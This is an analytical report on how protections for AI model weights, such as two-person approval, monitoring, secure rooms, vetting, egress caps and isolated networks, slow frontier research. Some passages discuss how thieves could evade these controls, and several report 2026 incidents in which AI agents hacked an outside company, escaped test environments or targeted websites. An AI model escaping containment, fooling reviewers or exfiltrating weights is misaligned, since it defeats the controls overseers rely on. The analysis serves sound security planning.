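Whether a reviewer can catch a hidden leak depends partly on how many requests they have to review. Suppose a hundred researchers each launch four runs a day, and there are five approvers. If every run needs approval, each approver gets 80 requests a day, which leaves six minutes for each in an eight-hour day with no other work. That is too little time for anyone to check unfamiliar interpretability code for a hidden leak. If only the riskiest tenth of runs need approval, each approver gets eight requests and has up to an hour for each. Requiring approval for every run would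 slow researchers more and could easily catch fewer thieves.

Requiring a second person's approval has some value even when the approver is careless. It leaves a record with two names on it, and a malicious insider has to put a false justification in writing. A thief with one stolen login also needs the second person's approval, although an approver who approves everything won't stop the thief. Spradlin and colleagues point out that even careful review does not protect against two insiders who collude, or against an attacker who has taken over several accounts.

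A teammate acting as approver can follow the code but wants the project to succeed, and will soon need a favour in return. A security officer has no stake in the project but may not be able to tell a normal request from a strange one. The SL5 draft requires only one of the two people to be a custodian, so the other can be someone who knows the research. The US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, but rotation also brings in approvers who know less about the project.

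AI reviewers could shorten the review queue. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck minor updates to changes that people have already approved. That leaves human reviewers more time for difficult cases. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool an AI reviewer. Attackers have the most reason to do this with code that will run beside the weights, so a company can use AI review to save time on routine changes and still have a person read anything that touches the weights directly.

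## Monitored computers, secure rooms and staff vetting

Monitoring lets researchers act without waiting for approval, while the company records what they do and looks for signs of theft. A monitored environment is a workstation, account or room where the company does this. Monitoring delays honest researchers when it raises false alarms, and the strictest monitoring also comes with a secure room and a background check.

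### Logs and alarms

On a monitored computer, software records the commands a researcher types, the files they open or copy and the machines they connect to. It sends these logs to a separate system that the researcher can't edit. Simple rules flag actions that are nearly always wrong, such as plugging in a storage device. Anomaly detection flags changes in behaviour, such as when an account that normally reads test results starts copying saved models at three in the morning. An analyst then investigates the alert, and the software may lock the account in the meantime.

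At SL3, RAND calls for automated anomaly detection and for people to watch sensitive interactions with the weights. It also suggests honeypots, which are decoys that honest employees have no reason to touch. At SL4, the company protects the logs in hardware so that an intruder can't erase evidence, and occasionally tests employees' integrity.

A company can also restrict the computer itself. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, describe a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer or video output. Its operating system does little more than log the user in and connect to the company's research systems. A thief could still copy what appears on the screen, but only as fast as a person can read and write. If the laptop's activity looks unusual, the company can lock it remotely. Researchers can't install their favourite tools on such a laptop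 or use the laptop without a connection.

Anomaly detection is less suited to researchers than to people who do much the same thing every day. Researchers open unfamiliar files when they start a new project, and they may work at midnight to meet a deadline. Designers of detection software also have few real thefts to learn from. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on nuclear facilities from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes insider threats as subtle and adaptive, with little data available for analysis. Software sensitive enough to catch a careful thief will therefore probably flag a lot of ordinary research.

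The time this takes from each researcher is easy to estimate:

Hours lost per month = false alerts per month × hours lost per alert

Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher sets off three false alerts a month and each alert locks their workspace for two hours. Each researcher would lose six hours, or just under 4% of a 160-hour month. Across 200 researchers, the loss would be 1,200 hours a month, the working time of seven or eight people. If the software blocked only the suspicious transfer and left the rest of the workspace open, each alert might take half an hour, and the loss would fall below 1%.

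The security team in this example has to clear 600 false alerts a month and may go years without an alert about a real theft. Analysts can easily start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, just as busy approvers approve requests without checking them properly.

### Rooms without phones

For the most sensitive work, a company can put the computers in a secure room, which governments call a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). Volkov and colleagues describe a room where people hand over their phones and belongings at the door, the walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. People can work as they like inside because it is so hard to take data out.

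The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls its secure areas Red Zones. It bans wireless devices in them, as well as windows that safety codes don't require. People enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following close behind. Every computer that can reach the isolated network must be in a Red Zone, even if it has no direct access to the weights, so a researcher couldn't work on that network from home or an ordinary desk.

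The draft allows Red Zones in city offices, such as in San Francisco, so researchers may only have to walk down the corridor rather than travel to a data centre. But once inside, they can't join a video call with an outside colleague or look up an error message on the web. They also can't use an AI assistant that runs on another company's servers, though their employer could run its own model on the isolated network. Each restriction is small, but having to leave the room makes a one-minute question take much longer to answer.

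Nobody seems to have measured the total effect. Volkov and colleagues ask in a footnote whether working in a SCIF would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten, and leave the question to future work. They were mainly considering outside auditors visiting for a particular job, whereas a company's own researchers might have to work in a SCIF every day.

### Five levels of staff vetting

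The SL5 draft also gives every position in the company a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Vetting, monitoring and personal obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; at SenL-1, new screening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
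| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | More intensive than at SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | More intensive than at SenL-3 | Also giving notice of travel; acknowledging two-party authorization |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with new screening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

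The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the US government's long questionnaire for security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It also screens people again if they move to a more sensitive job or if monitoring turns up something worrying. In the US government, automated checks are similarly replacing reinvestigations every five or ten years, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

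People at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the company logs everything they do. Two authorized people must be present at all times, so a custodian who wants to fix a crashed training run at midnight has to find a colleague to come too.

The escort rule could slow research more than anything else in this part of the draft. Most researchers would need an escort whenever they used the isolated network, unless the company promoted them to SenL-5, and promoting many of them would defeat the purpose of having a small group of custodians. The size of the slowdown depends largely on how many people one custodian can escort at once. Watching ten researchers in a room takes a tenth as much of the custodian's time per researcher as escorting one, but the custodian is less likely to notice what any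 of them is typing.

Some people will turn down these jobs or leave them. A researcher with family abroad would have to keep reporting foreign contacts, on top of any nationality limits. A custodian would have to accept restrictions that continue after the job ends. Ordinary complaints may also become riskier. The US government guidance that the draft builds on recommends using personnel records to look for insider threats, because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. A researcher who knows this may hesitate to criticise a manager. It is unknown how many researchers would refuse such conditions, but a rival with looser rules could hire those who do.

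The law may also limit what a company can do. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they describe is feasible under California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's biometric data law. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there.

### Studies of monitored employees

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly to find out whether it makes people work harder. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people. Some studies compared monitored and unmonitored people, while others asked employees how much they were monitored.

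The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). Correlations of this size account for about 1% of the variation in satisfaction or stress between people.

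Another 2022 meta-analysis, led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covered more than 23,000 people and also found no link between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. König's broader review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), reached the same conclusion, but suggested that the average effects may be small because opposing effects cancel out.

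Some individual studies do find that monitoring affects performance. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) surveyed 223 employees in China and found that monitoring improved performance, whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent problems. Scientific American also describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork. Top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they could turn monitoring off but weren't told why they had that option. It didn't fall when they were told they had earned the option through good work.

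How a company uses monitoring seems to matter more than whether it monitors. In the pooled studies by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.31 where the system gave employees feedback, and −0.25 where they had performance targets to meet. Security monitoring is meant to detect theft and doesn't need to score anyone's output, so it may avoid the worst of these effects. But it can easily signal distrust, and *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of digitally managed work, identifies distrust as a reason employees react badly. Ravid found that employees who understood the monitoring thought it was fairer. An AI company can explain what it records and why, but it can't publish exactly what triggers an alert without helping thieves avoid detection.

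Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored employees (0.09). This is weak evidence about theft, because the measure includes things like browsing the web during working hours, and employers may choose to monitor workplaces that already have more misconduct.

These workers are not much like AI researchers. The average age in the pooled samples was under 29, half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the workplace studies in this field are concentrated in call centres. In one laboratory experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. A call centre can count calls, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea works, and the idea often depends on a conversation with a colleague. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* cites research linking monitoring by supervisors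 to less creativity and less sharing of knowledge, which are closer to what an AI company would worry about. It also cites work in which monitored people got more done. Scientists at US weapons laboratories, who have lived through security crackdowns, are a better comparison.

The studies also measure how people respond to being watched. They don't cover locked workspaces, rooms without phones or waiting for an escort. If their results carry over to AI companies at all, they suggest that logging by itself would take up little research time, and that most of the lost time would come from false alarms and secure rooms.

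### Monitoring instead of prohibition

If a company can catch misuse quickly, it can take the risk of giving more people access. Volkov and colleagues make this argument about outside auditors. They start from two leaks. Mistral, a French AI company, shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it. Volkov and colleagues would still let auditors work with the weights themselves, in a secure room or through a locked-down laptop. They think that only letting auditors send prompts and read answers is too strict for a good audit and makes interpretability work almost impossible.

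The same argument applies to a company's own staff. For example, the evaluation researcher who suspected a faulty file conversion could check it in a monitored room the same afternoon. Monitoring could also help settle the dispute among RAND's experts over whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, because hundreds might be acceptable if none of them could copy the file unnoticed.

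But detecting a theft isn't enough if the thief can copy a terabyte in thirteen minutes. If the software raises an alert after one minute and an analyst takes half an hour to respond, the thief already has the whole file. Anthropic took no more than 90 minutes to cut off the contractors who misused its models, but a thief copying at that rate could take nearly seven terabytes in 90 minutes.

An automatic lock after one minute would stop the thief from copying even a tenth of a one-terabyte file. It would also lock out every honest researcher who set off the same alarm, because no analyst would check first. The company can avoid this trade-off by slowing the copying. If data could leave the machines at only ten megabytes a second, a terabyte would take about 28 hours, and an analyst could phone the researcher before locking anything. RAND's SL4 list therefore includes hardware limits on output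 as well as better monitoring.

After a theft, logs can help identify the thief. The risk of being identified should deter an employee who wants to keep a career in AI, but it matters much less to one who plans to leave the country, or to a spy using someone else's login.

Monitoring is a poorer substitute for restricting access to algorithmic secrets because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, some can leak through a glimpse of a screen. The company's computers also would not record a secret shared in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, is compact enough to slip out in casual talk at a party.

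## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

Network controls can help protect model weights because the file is so large, though they can't stop someone from repeating a secret in conversation. An outbound data limit, also called an egress bandwidth control, caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Most research results are much smaller than the weights, so the right cap can make a theft take days or weeks while results still come out in seconds. The cap applies equally to honest researchers, spies and intruders with stolen logins, so it still works when vetting and approvals have failed.

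### What fits through the cap

If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the machines holding them can together send out one megabyte a second, sending out the weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A million tokens of the model's text, about 4 megabytes, would take about 4 seconds.

Interpretability researchers need much more data, because they study the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes text. If each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each, then for a million tokens

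Activations from one layer = 1,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 33 gigabytes

Under the cap on outgoing data, activations from one layer would take about 9 hours to leave the network. Activations from 100 layers would take 38 days, more than three times as long as the weights. A cap high enough to let all these activations out in four hours would let the weights out in just over an hour.

| What leaves the machines | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
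|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A million tokens of text | 4 megabytes | 4 seconds |
| The 20 likeliest next tokens, with probabilities, at each of a million positions | 120 megabytes | 2 minutes |
| Probabilities for all 100,000 possible tokens at each of a million positions | 200 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| Activations from one layer for a million tokens | 33 gigabytes | 9 hours |
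| Activations from 100 layers for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 38 days |

This cap barely affects sampling, or evaluations that don't need every probability. Interpretability researchers have to do their analysis inside the data centre, where the weights are, and send out only the result. For example, they might train a probe, a simple detector that checks whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. Training the probe requires reading all 33 gigabytes inside the data centre, but the finished probe needs only one number for each of the 16,384 activations. That is about 33 kilobytes, which can be sent out in a fraction of a second.

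How much the cap on outgoing data slows researchers depends on the other rules for machines that hold the weights. If researchers can write and run their own programs there, they mainly lose the convenience of downloading data to explore later. But if every program needs a signature first, the cap forces researchers to do interpretability work in the part of the network with the longest waits. This may explain why some of RAND's experts expected outbound data limits to cause little disruption while others called them crippling. Both groups could be right if the first was thinking of sampling and the second of interpretability.

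All the machines in the group share the cap. One megabyte a second carries about 250,000 tokens of text, so 200 people sampling at once would each get 1,250 tokens a second, far more than anyone can read. But 10,000 AI agents each producing 100 tokens a second would need four megabytes a second if all their output had to leave the network. A cap that high would let a thief copy the weights in under three days.

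A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would make the model somewhat worse, but it would cut the file from a terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the transfer time from 11.6 days to just under three. A thief who uses the whole connection is easy to notice, but one who hid the theft by using only 1% of the connection would need more than three years for the full file, or over nine months for the shrunken one. Companies therefore have good reason to record how much data each person and program sends out, in addition to capping the total.

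The cap protects small models much less than large ones. An attacker could copy out a ten-gigabyte model in under three hours without exceeding it. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues say the method assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs researchers need, and that a company needs other controls if they aren't.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls in May 2025. They were part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as more unusual and experimental than the other main controls.

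At that stage, the limits mainly helped detect theft. If an unusual amount of data starts to leave, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into many of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still wrote of making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, rather than impossible.

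The same report lists controls that block some ways around a cap. Nobody can write the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and the systems reject requests for sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid. The second rule could inconvenience a travelling researcher, but it stops a thief from using a stolen login on their own computer.

Before capping outgoing data, a company has to find out what data already leaves and why. Anthropic called the limits a "forcing function" for understanding this, and said the work had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Some researchers who regularly copied large files out of the protected machines presumably had to change how they worked. Anthropic does not publish the cap or any estimate of its effect on staff.

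By August 2026, Anthropic had gone further and blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unlike a cap, which slows every transfer, a default block stops programs from contacting any unapproved address. This can also interfere with downloads, because a program has to send a request before it can receive a file. A training job that fetches a dataset when it starts, or reports its progress to an outside website, would fail until someone added an exception.

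The block was one result of a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

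If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, they put in about 25 to 38 person-years. That is a lot of work, but it mostly took time away from products rather than research, and Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers took part. The engineers also did much more than limit outbound traffic. For example, they reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. A company does most of this work only once, so the total is of little use for estimating how much longer an experiment takes afterwards.

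### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that its limits on outgoing data were a step towards this. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes what such a network would look like.

The draft divides the isolated network into an outer zone, where people write code, study results and work with less sensitive models, and the weight enclaves inside it. Hardware at the edge of each enclave enforces the outbound data limit, so an intruder who has taken over the software still can't exceed it. A thief would have to get the weights past this limit and then out of the isolated network, perhaps on a smuggled drive.

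A researcher in the outer zone can send prompts to a model in an enclave and read its answers, much as a customer would. An AI model that does research runs in an enclave and writes the code for an experiment. The code crosses into the outer zone as text, one of the confined machines there runs it, and the results go back to the model.

An AI model can run hundreds of quick experiments on small models without waiting for approval, but code that changes or inspects a large model's weights still needs someone to sign off. If AI models take over much of the research, experiments on small models could get even further ahead of experiments on the largest ones.

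Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to fit more work under the outbound limit. The enclave could combine results before sending them, or remove thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If reasoning made up 90% of the text from the 10,000 agents above, removing it would cut their traffic from 4 megabytes a second to 0.4. But researchers often need the reasoning to understand why an agent did something strange, so they would have to search it with approved tools inside the enclave. The model could also send only a high-level plan, which a less capable model in the outer zone would carry out. That would save more bandwidth, but the weaker model might misunderstand the plan and test the wrong thing.

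The case for isolation is much stronger for a model that the company hasn't released. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more from a model's research than from selling access to it. A company that sells access to the same model also has to run it on connected machines. Isolating the researchers' copies then protects the model less, because a thief can go after the copies that answer customers' prompts.

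### Bringing in software and data

Isolation also makes it harder to bring material in. Under the SL5 draft, everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software checks the material for harmful content, such as malicious code, training examples that teach a model hidden behaviour, or text written to make a model ignore its rules. Material that passes can enter the isolated network, and the rest stays in quarantine. People review all of the quarantined material or a large enough sample to check that the software works.

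On an ordinary computer, a researcher can install a software package and the packages it depends on with one command. On an isolated network, the command works only for packages the company has already brought in, and the researcher has to request any others. If each request takes half a day and the researcher discovers three missing dependencies one after another, the installation takes two days. Requesting the package and all its dependencies together could reduce that to half a day.

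A company can avoid most of these requests by keeping a regularly updated internal copy of the packages researchers commonly use. An AI model on the isolated network could also write a small missing function, which may be quicker than importing a package. The delay would then mainly affect people who need a new or obscure package. If they need it inside a weight enclave, it also has to be tested and signed.

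Bringing in new data causes similar delays. A new set of test questions or a recent paper can be copied in as a file, and waiting a day for it may not matter. Live websites are harder to replace, because testing whether an agent can search the web or book a flight requires sites that respond to what the agent does, and saved pages can't. The company can build imitation websites inside the network, but somebody has to maintain them, and an agent may behave differently on the real ones.

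Screening a whole training set creates a lot of work for reviewers. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion documents, people would have a million harmless documents to check. At five minutes each, that is about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some forty people. A company would probably review a sample and discard the rest, since losing 0.1% of its training data would hardly matter. But it can't discard a flagged software update that its researchers need.

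The screening would most hinder researchers who study attacks on AI models. They work with collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and poisoned training data, both of which the software screens for. The draft requires screening regardless of what the data is for, so their datasets would keep ending up in quarantine. A company that wants this research to continue would need reviewers who can recognise a legitimate set of attacks, and a separate place to keep it.

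It is uncertain how much protection researchers get in return for these delays. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for detecting such content are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether good enough methods will be developed. Companies can set stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and infrastructure code. That would reduce false alarms for some lower-risk data, but it wouldn't make the detection methods more accurate.

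### Training across several sites

The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit in one facility. The outer network can connect several sites, but every link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried between sites.

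This rule is a serious problem for a company that wants to split one training run between sites. In a common arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different examples. The sites then exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change, and combine them so that every copy makes the same update. Each weight has one gradient, so without compression an exchange is about as large as the model. For the one-terabyte example, an exchange at one megabyte a second would take 11.6 days, but the training run might need another within seconds or minutes.

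A courier driving a terabyte to a site two hours away would be much faster, moving about 139 megabytes a second, although encrypting, loading and checking the drive would add to the time. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites carry out reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients on physical media once a day. Reinforcement learning may suit this better than other training, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do alone. But each site's copy of the model would diverge from the others during the day, and combining their changes might work less well than training the copies together.

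How much the company loses depends on whether its largest run fits in one facility. If it does, the company can train the model there and send finished copies to its other enclaves by courier, which adds a day or so. If the run needs two equally large sites and the company can use only one, a three-month run takes six months. The company could instead train a smaller model or accept weaker security during the run. For such a company, this one rule could easily slow research more than all the time its researchers spend waiting for approvals.

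In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, they expect the rule on physical media to severely restrict or prevent training across sites. They ask for evidence on the security of such connections, and for ways to train with physical deliveries if the rule has to stay.

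### Interruptions to research in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted research to isolate their systems more strictly, to contain their own models rather than to prevent theft. An outbound data limit does little to contain a model, because the commands for attacking a website take up only a few kilobytes. Cutting off the internet helps with both containment and theft. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and they expect many of the same defences to work against it.

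In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected research one workload at a time to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Seetharaman writes that the company did not answer questions about when the pause began.

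On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra, its upcoming model, were waiting to move to more isolated systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems already in use, and a company could avoid some of it by building isolated systems before it needs them.

OpenAI said the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who estimate that the computing for investigating the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of delayed research. The pause was temporary, but OpenAI's expanded monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI said this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors.

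Despite the first round of work, OpenAI's agents escaped another secure test environment, and the company paused training again in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

Anthropic also had incidents in which models reached real computer systems during security tests. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but Anthropic kept some of the riskiest environments off until someone could review them by hand or an updated detector was ready.

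In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models targeted websites, including government ones. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company was improving its monitoring too. It is unclear how long the suspension will last or how it affects research. Evaluations that only need a model's answers can continue, but researchers who test how agents behave on the live web have to use imitation websites or wait.

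## How large the loss is

No frontier AI company appears to have published a measurement of how much its security slows its research. The percentages people cite are hypothetical, and the most detailed public forecast of AI companies' security leaves out this loss. Researchers can still calculate the loss under stated assumptions and look at how secrecy affected research in other fields.

### What companies have disclosed

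Anthropic has come closest to measuring the loss. It built prototypes of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices, and ran workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype tests probably understate the loss from full isolation, because Anthropic postponed the matching physical security. They would leave out most of the time that researchers lose to escorts and secure rooms, and the experiments they would drop to avoid making a request.

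Other company statements are vaguer. When introducing its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) warned that stronger protection for weights and tighter limits on deployment "may also slow down the rate of innovation". Anthropic's 2025 assurance about engineering speed covered only a few of more than 100 new controls. The company also disclosed that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, at the low end of the 5–10% it had expected to need. This figure reflects a salary cost and doesn't measure how fast other employees work.

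Research on automating AI development has the same problem. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information companies choose to release.

Researchers' own estimates of how much time they lose would be of limited use. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to judge how much its models speed up research. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Researchers could misjudge the effect of security just as badly, because they will remember a locked workspace but won't know what colleagues in other compartments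 would have suggested.

### The figures in circulation

The best-known figure is a 10% slowdown, from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He asks the reader to imagine security measures that slow research by this much, and argues that the United States would be better off if every company accepted them. He doesn't derive the number or tie it to particular measures. His list of what is needed to stop the most capable states includes fully isolated data centres, secure rooms for all research staff and approval from several people to run any code. He doesn't suggest that all of these together would slow research by only 10%.

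Brundage's 50% is also hypothetical, chosen to illustrate a slowdown so large that no company could accept it while its competitors were only months behind. Brundage thinks most single measures would cause a much smaller slowdown, but that introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive. Since neither essay presents its figure as an estimate, 10% and 50% are not the low and high ends of an estimated range.

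Small losses can add up to a large one. If five measures each reduced the remaining speed by 10%, the company would keep 0.9^5, or about 59%, of its original speed. The total loss could be smaller, since one approval may satisfy several rules, or larger, if a researcher needs an escort to reach the person who gives approvals.

Thiergart, who is leading the effort to design SL5, said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. This is an informed judgement, but Thiergart did not estimate the size of the loss.

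*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop, includes a table of slowdowns caused by sabotage from the other side. In it, the leading US company loses 5% of its research speed by December 2027 and its Chinese rival loses 40%. The supplement has no equivalent table for time that companies lose to their own security.

In the forecast, Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company used the weights in their daily research in late 2024. The number with broad access to recent algorithmic secrets grows to 2,000 by the end of 2026, then falls to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December. Research speeds up enormously over the same months because AI models take over the work, so the scenario can't show how much a company would lose by excluding 95% of these employees while it still depended on them.

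*AI 2027* judges how much two security measures would slow research. After a theft, the fictional company closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, with "a relatively low penalty to progress". Copying its ten-terabyte model would then take more than three months, or a little over one megabyte a second, which is close to the cap in the earlier examples. But the company keeps the fast links between data centres training a model together, because slowing those would hold back progress too much. Both judgements are consistent with the arithmetic of outbound data limits, but *AI 2027* gives no percentage for either.

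### A model of the total loss

Suppose a share s of research time goes to work that needs the protected weights, and that security makes this work take k times as long. If nothing else changes, research that used to take one month now takes (1 − s) + s × k months, so

Research speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s × k)

where 1 is the speed without the restrictions. The approval delay discussed earlier is one part of k. For example, if a one-hour experiment needs an hour's wait every time, k is 2 before counting secure rooms, false alarms or missing software.

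| Share of work that needs the weights (s) | Loss if it takes twice as long (k = 2) | Loss if it takes five times as long (k = 5) | Loss if it takes ten times as long (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| 80% | 44% | 76% | 88% |

Nobody outside the companies knows s or k, but the model helps clarify what people disagree about. If a fifth of the work needs the weights, a 10% loss means this work takes about 1.6 times as long, and a 50% loss means it takes six times as long. The smaller loss is plausible for a company with good interfaces and an approver on call. The larger would be plausible if every small change to an interpretability experiment needed newly signed code.

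A small s greatly reduces the loss, which is why Brundage emphasizes the claim that almost all uses of a model don't need direct access. But the loss can still be large if k is very large. If 5% of the work takes ten times as long, the company loses almost a third of its speed. Volkov and colleagues considered slowdowns ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a factor of ten. For a company whose researchers do a fifth of their work in secure rooms, that range means losing between 5% and 64% of its speed.

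The two numbers also depend on each other. A company can remove fine-tuning from s by building an interface that lets researchers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and it raises s when it puts more systems inside the restricted network. The relevant s is the share of people's work that the restrictions interrupt, which could be far smaller than the share of computing that takes place in weight enclaves.

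Compartments also slow down work that doesn't use the weights, so the model omits their effect. Suppose they make all research take 10% longer because people repeat each other's experiments and miss useful advice. With s at 20% and k at 2, research that would have taken a month takes 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 months, and the loss rises from 17% to 24%.

The model also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they would probably switch to projects with fewer restrictions. The company might then run almost as many experiments per month, even though it had stopped learning certain things about its largest models. If it counted only finished experiments, it could miss this loss completely.

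These are losses in a normal month, after people have learned the new system. Switching to it also takes time. In a November 2024 workshop poll that Dean reports, 15 of 27 participants doubted that even a US government effort with more than $100 billion could put SL5 in place across an entire frontier AI project within six months, the SL5 Task Force's target. Pauses like OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models also count as time lost to the change. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and most other work continued.

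### When computing power sets the pace

The formula treats researchers' time as the limiting resource. At a frontier company, the limit is often computing power, and then much of the delay may not slow research at all. Suppose a team has enough chips for four large experiments a week, and its researchers can prepare ten. If security cuts that number to six, the team still runs four, though they may be slightly worse because it has fewer ideas to choose from. If security cuts the number to three, some chips stand idle and the team loses a quarter of its experiments.

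An approval that arrives while a job is waiting for chips doesn't delay the job. Large training runs may queue for days, which is another reason approvals slow them less than they slow debugging.

Economists often use a smoother version of this idea, in which progress depends on both inputs:

Progress = (computing power)^a × (research labour)^b

Here a and b measure how much each input matters. If b is 0.5, halving the effective research labour leaves 0.5^0.5 = 71% of the original progress, a loss of 29%. If b is 0.25, the loss is 16%. *AI 2027* plainly treats computing power as very important. In its scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

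Taking labour away could do a lot of harm even if adding more does little good. A company with more programmers than its chips can keep busy gains little from hiring another thousand, but it could still lose a lot if delays left the chips without work. The smooth formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats gains and losses the same way. It is also better suited to modelling lost staff than delays, since doubling the number of researchers doesn't make up for having to wait for approval at each step of a long investigation.

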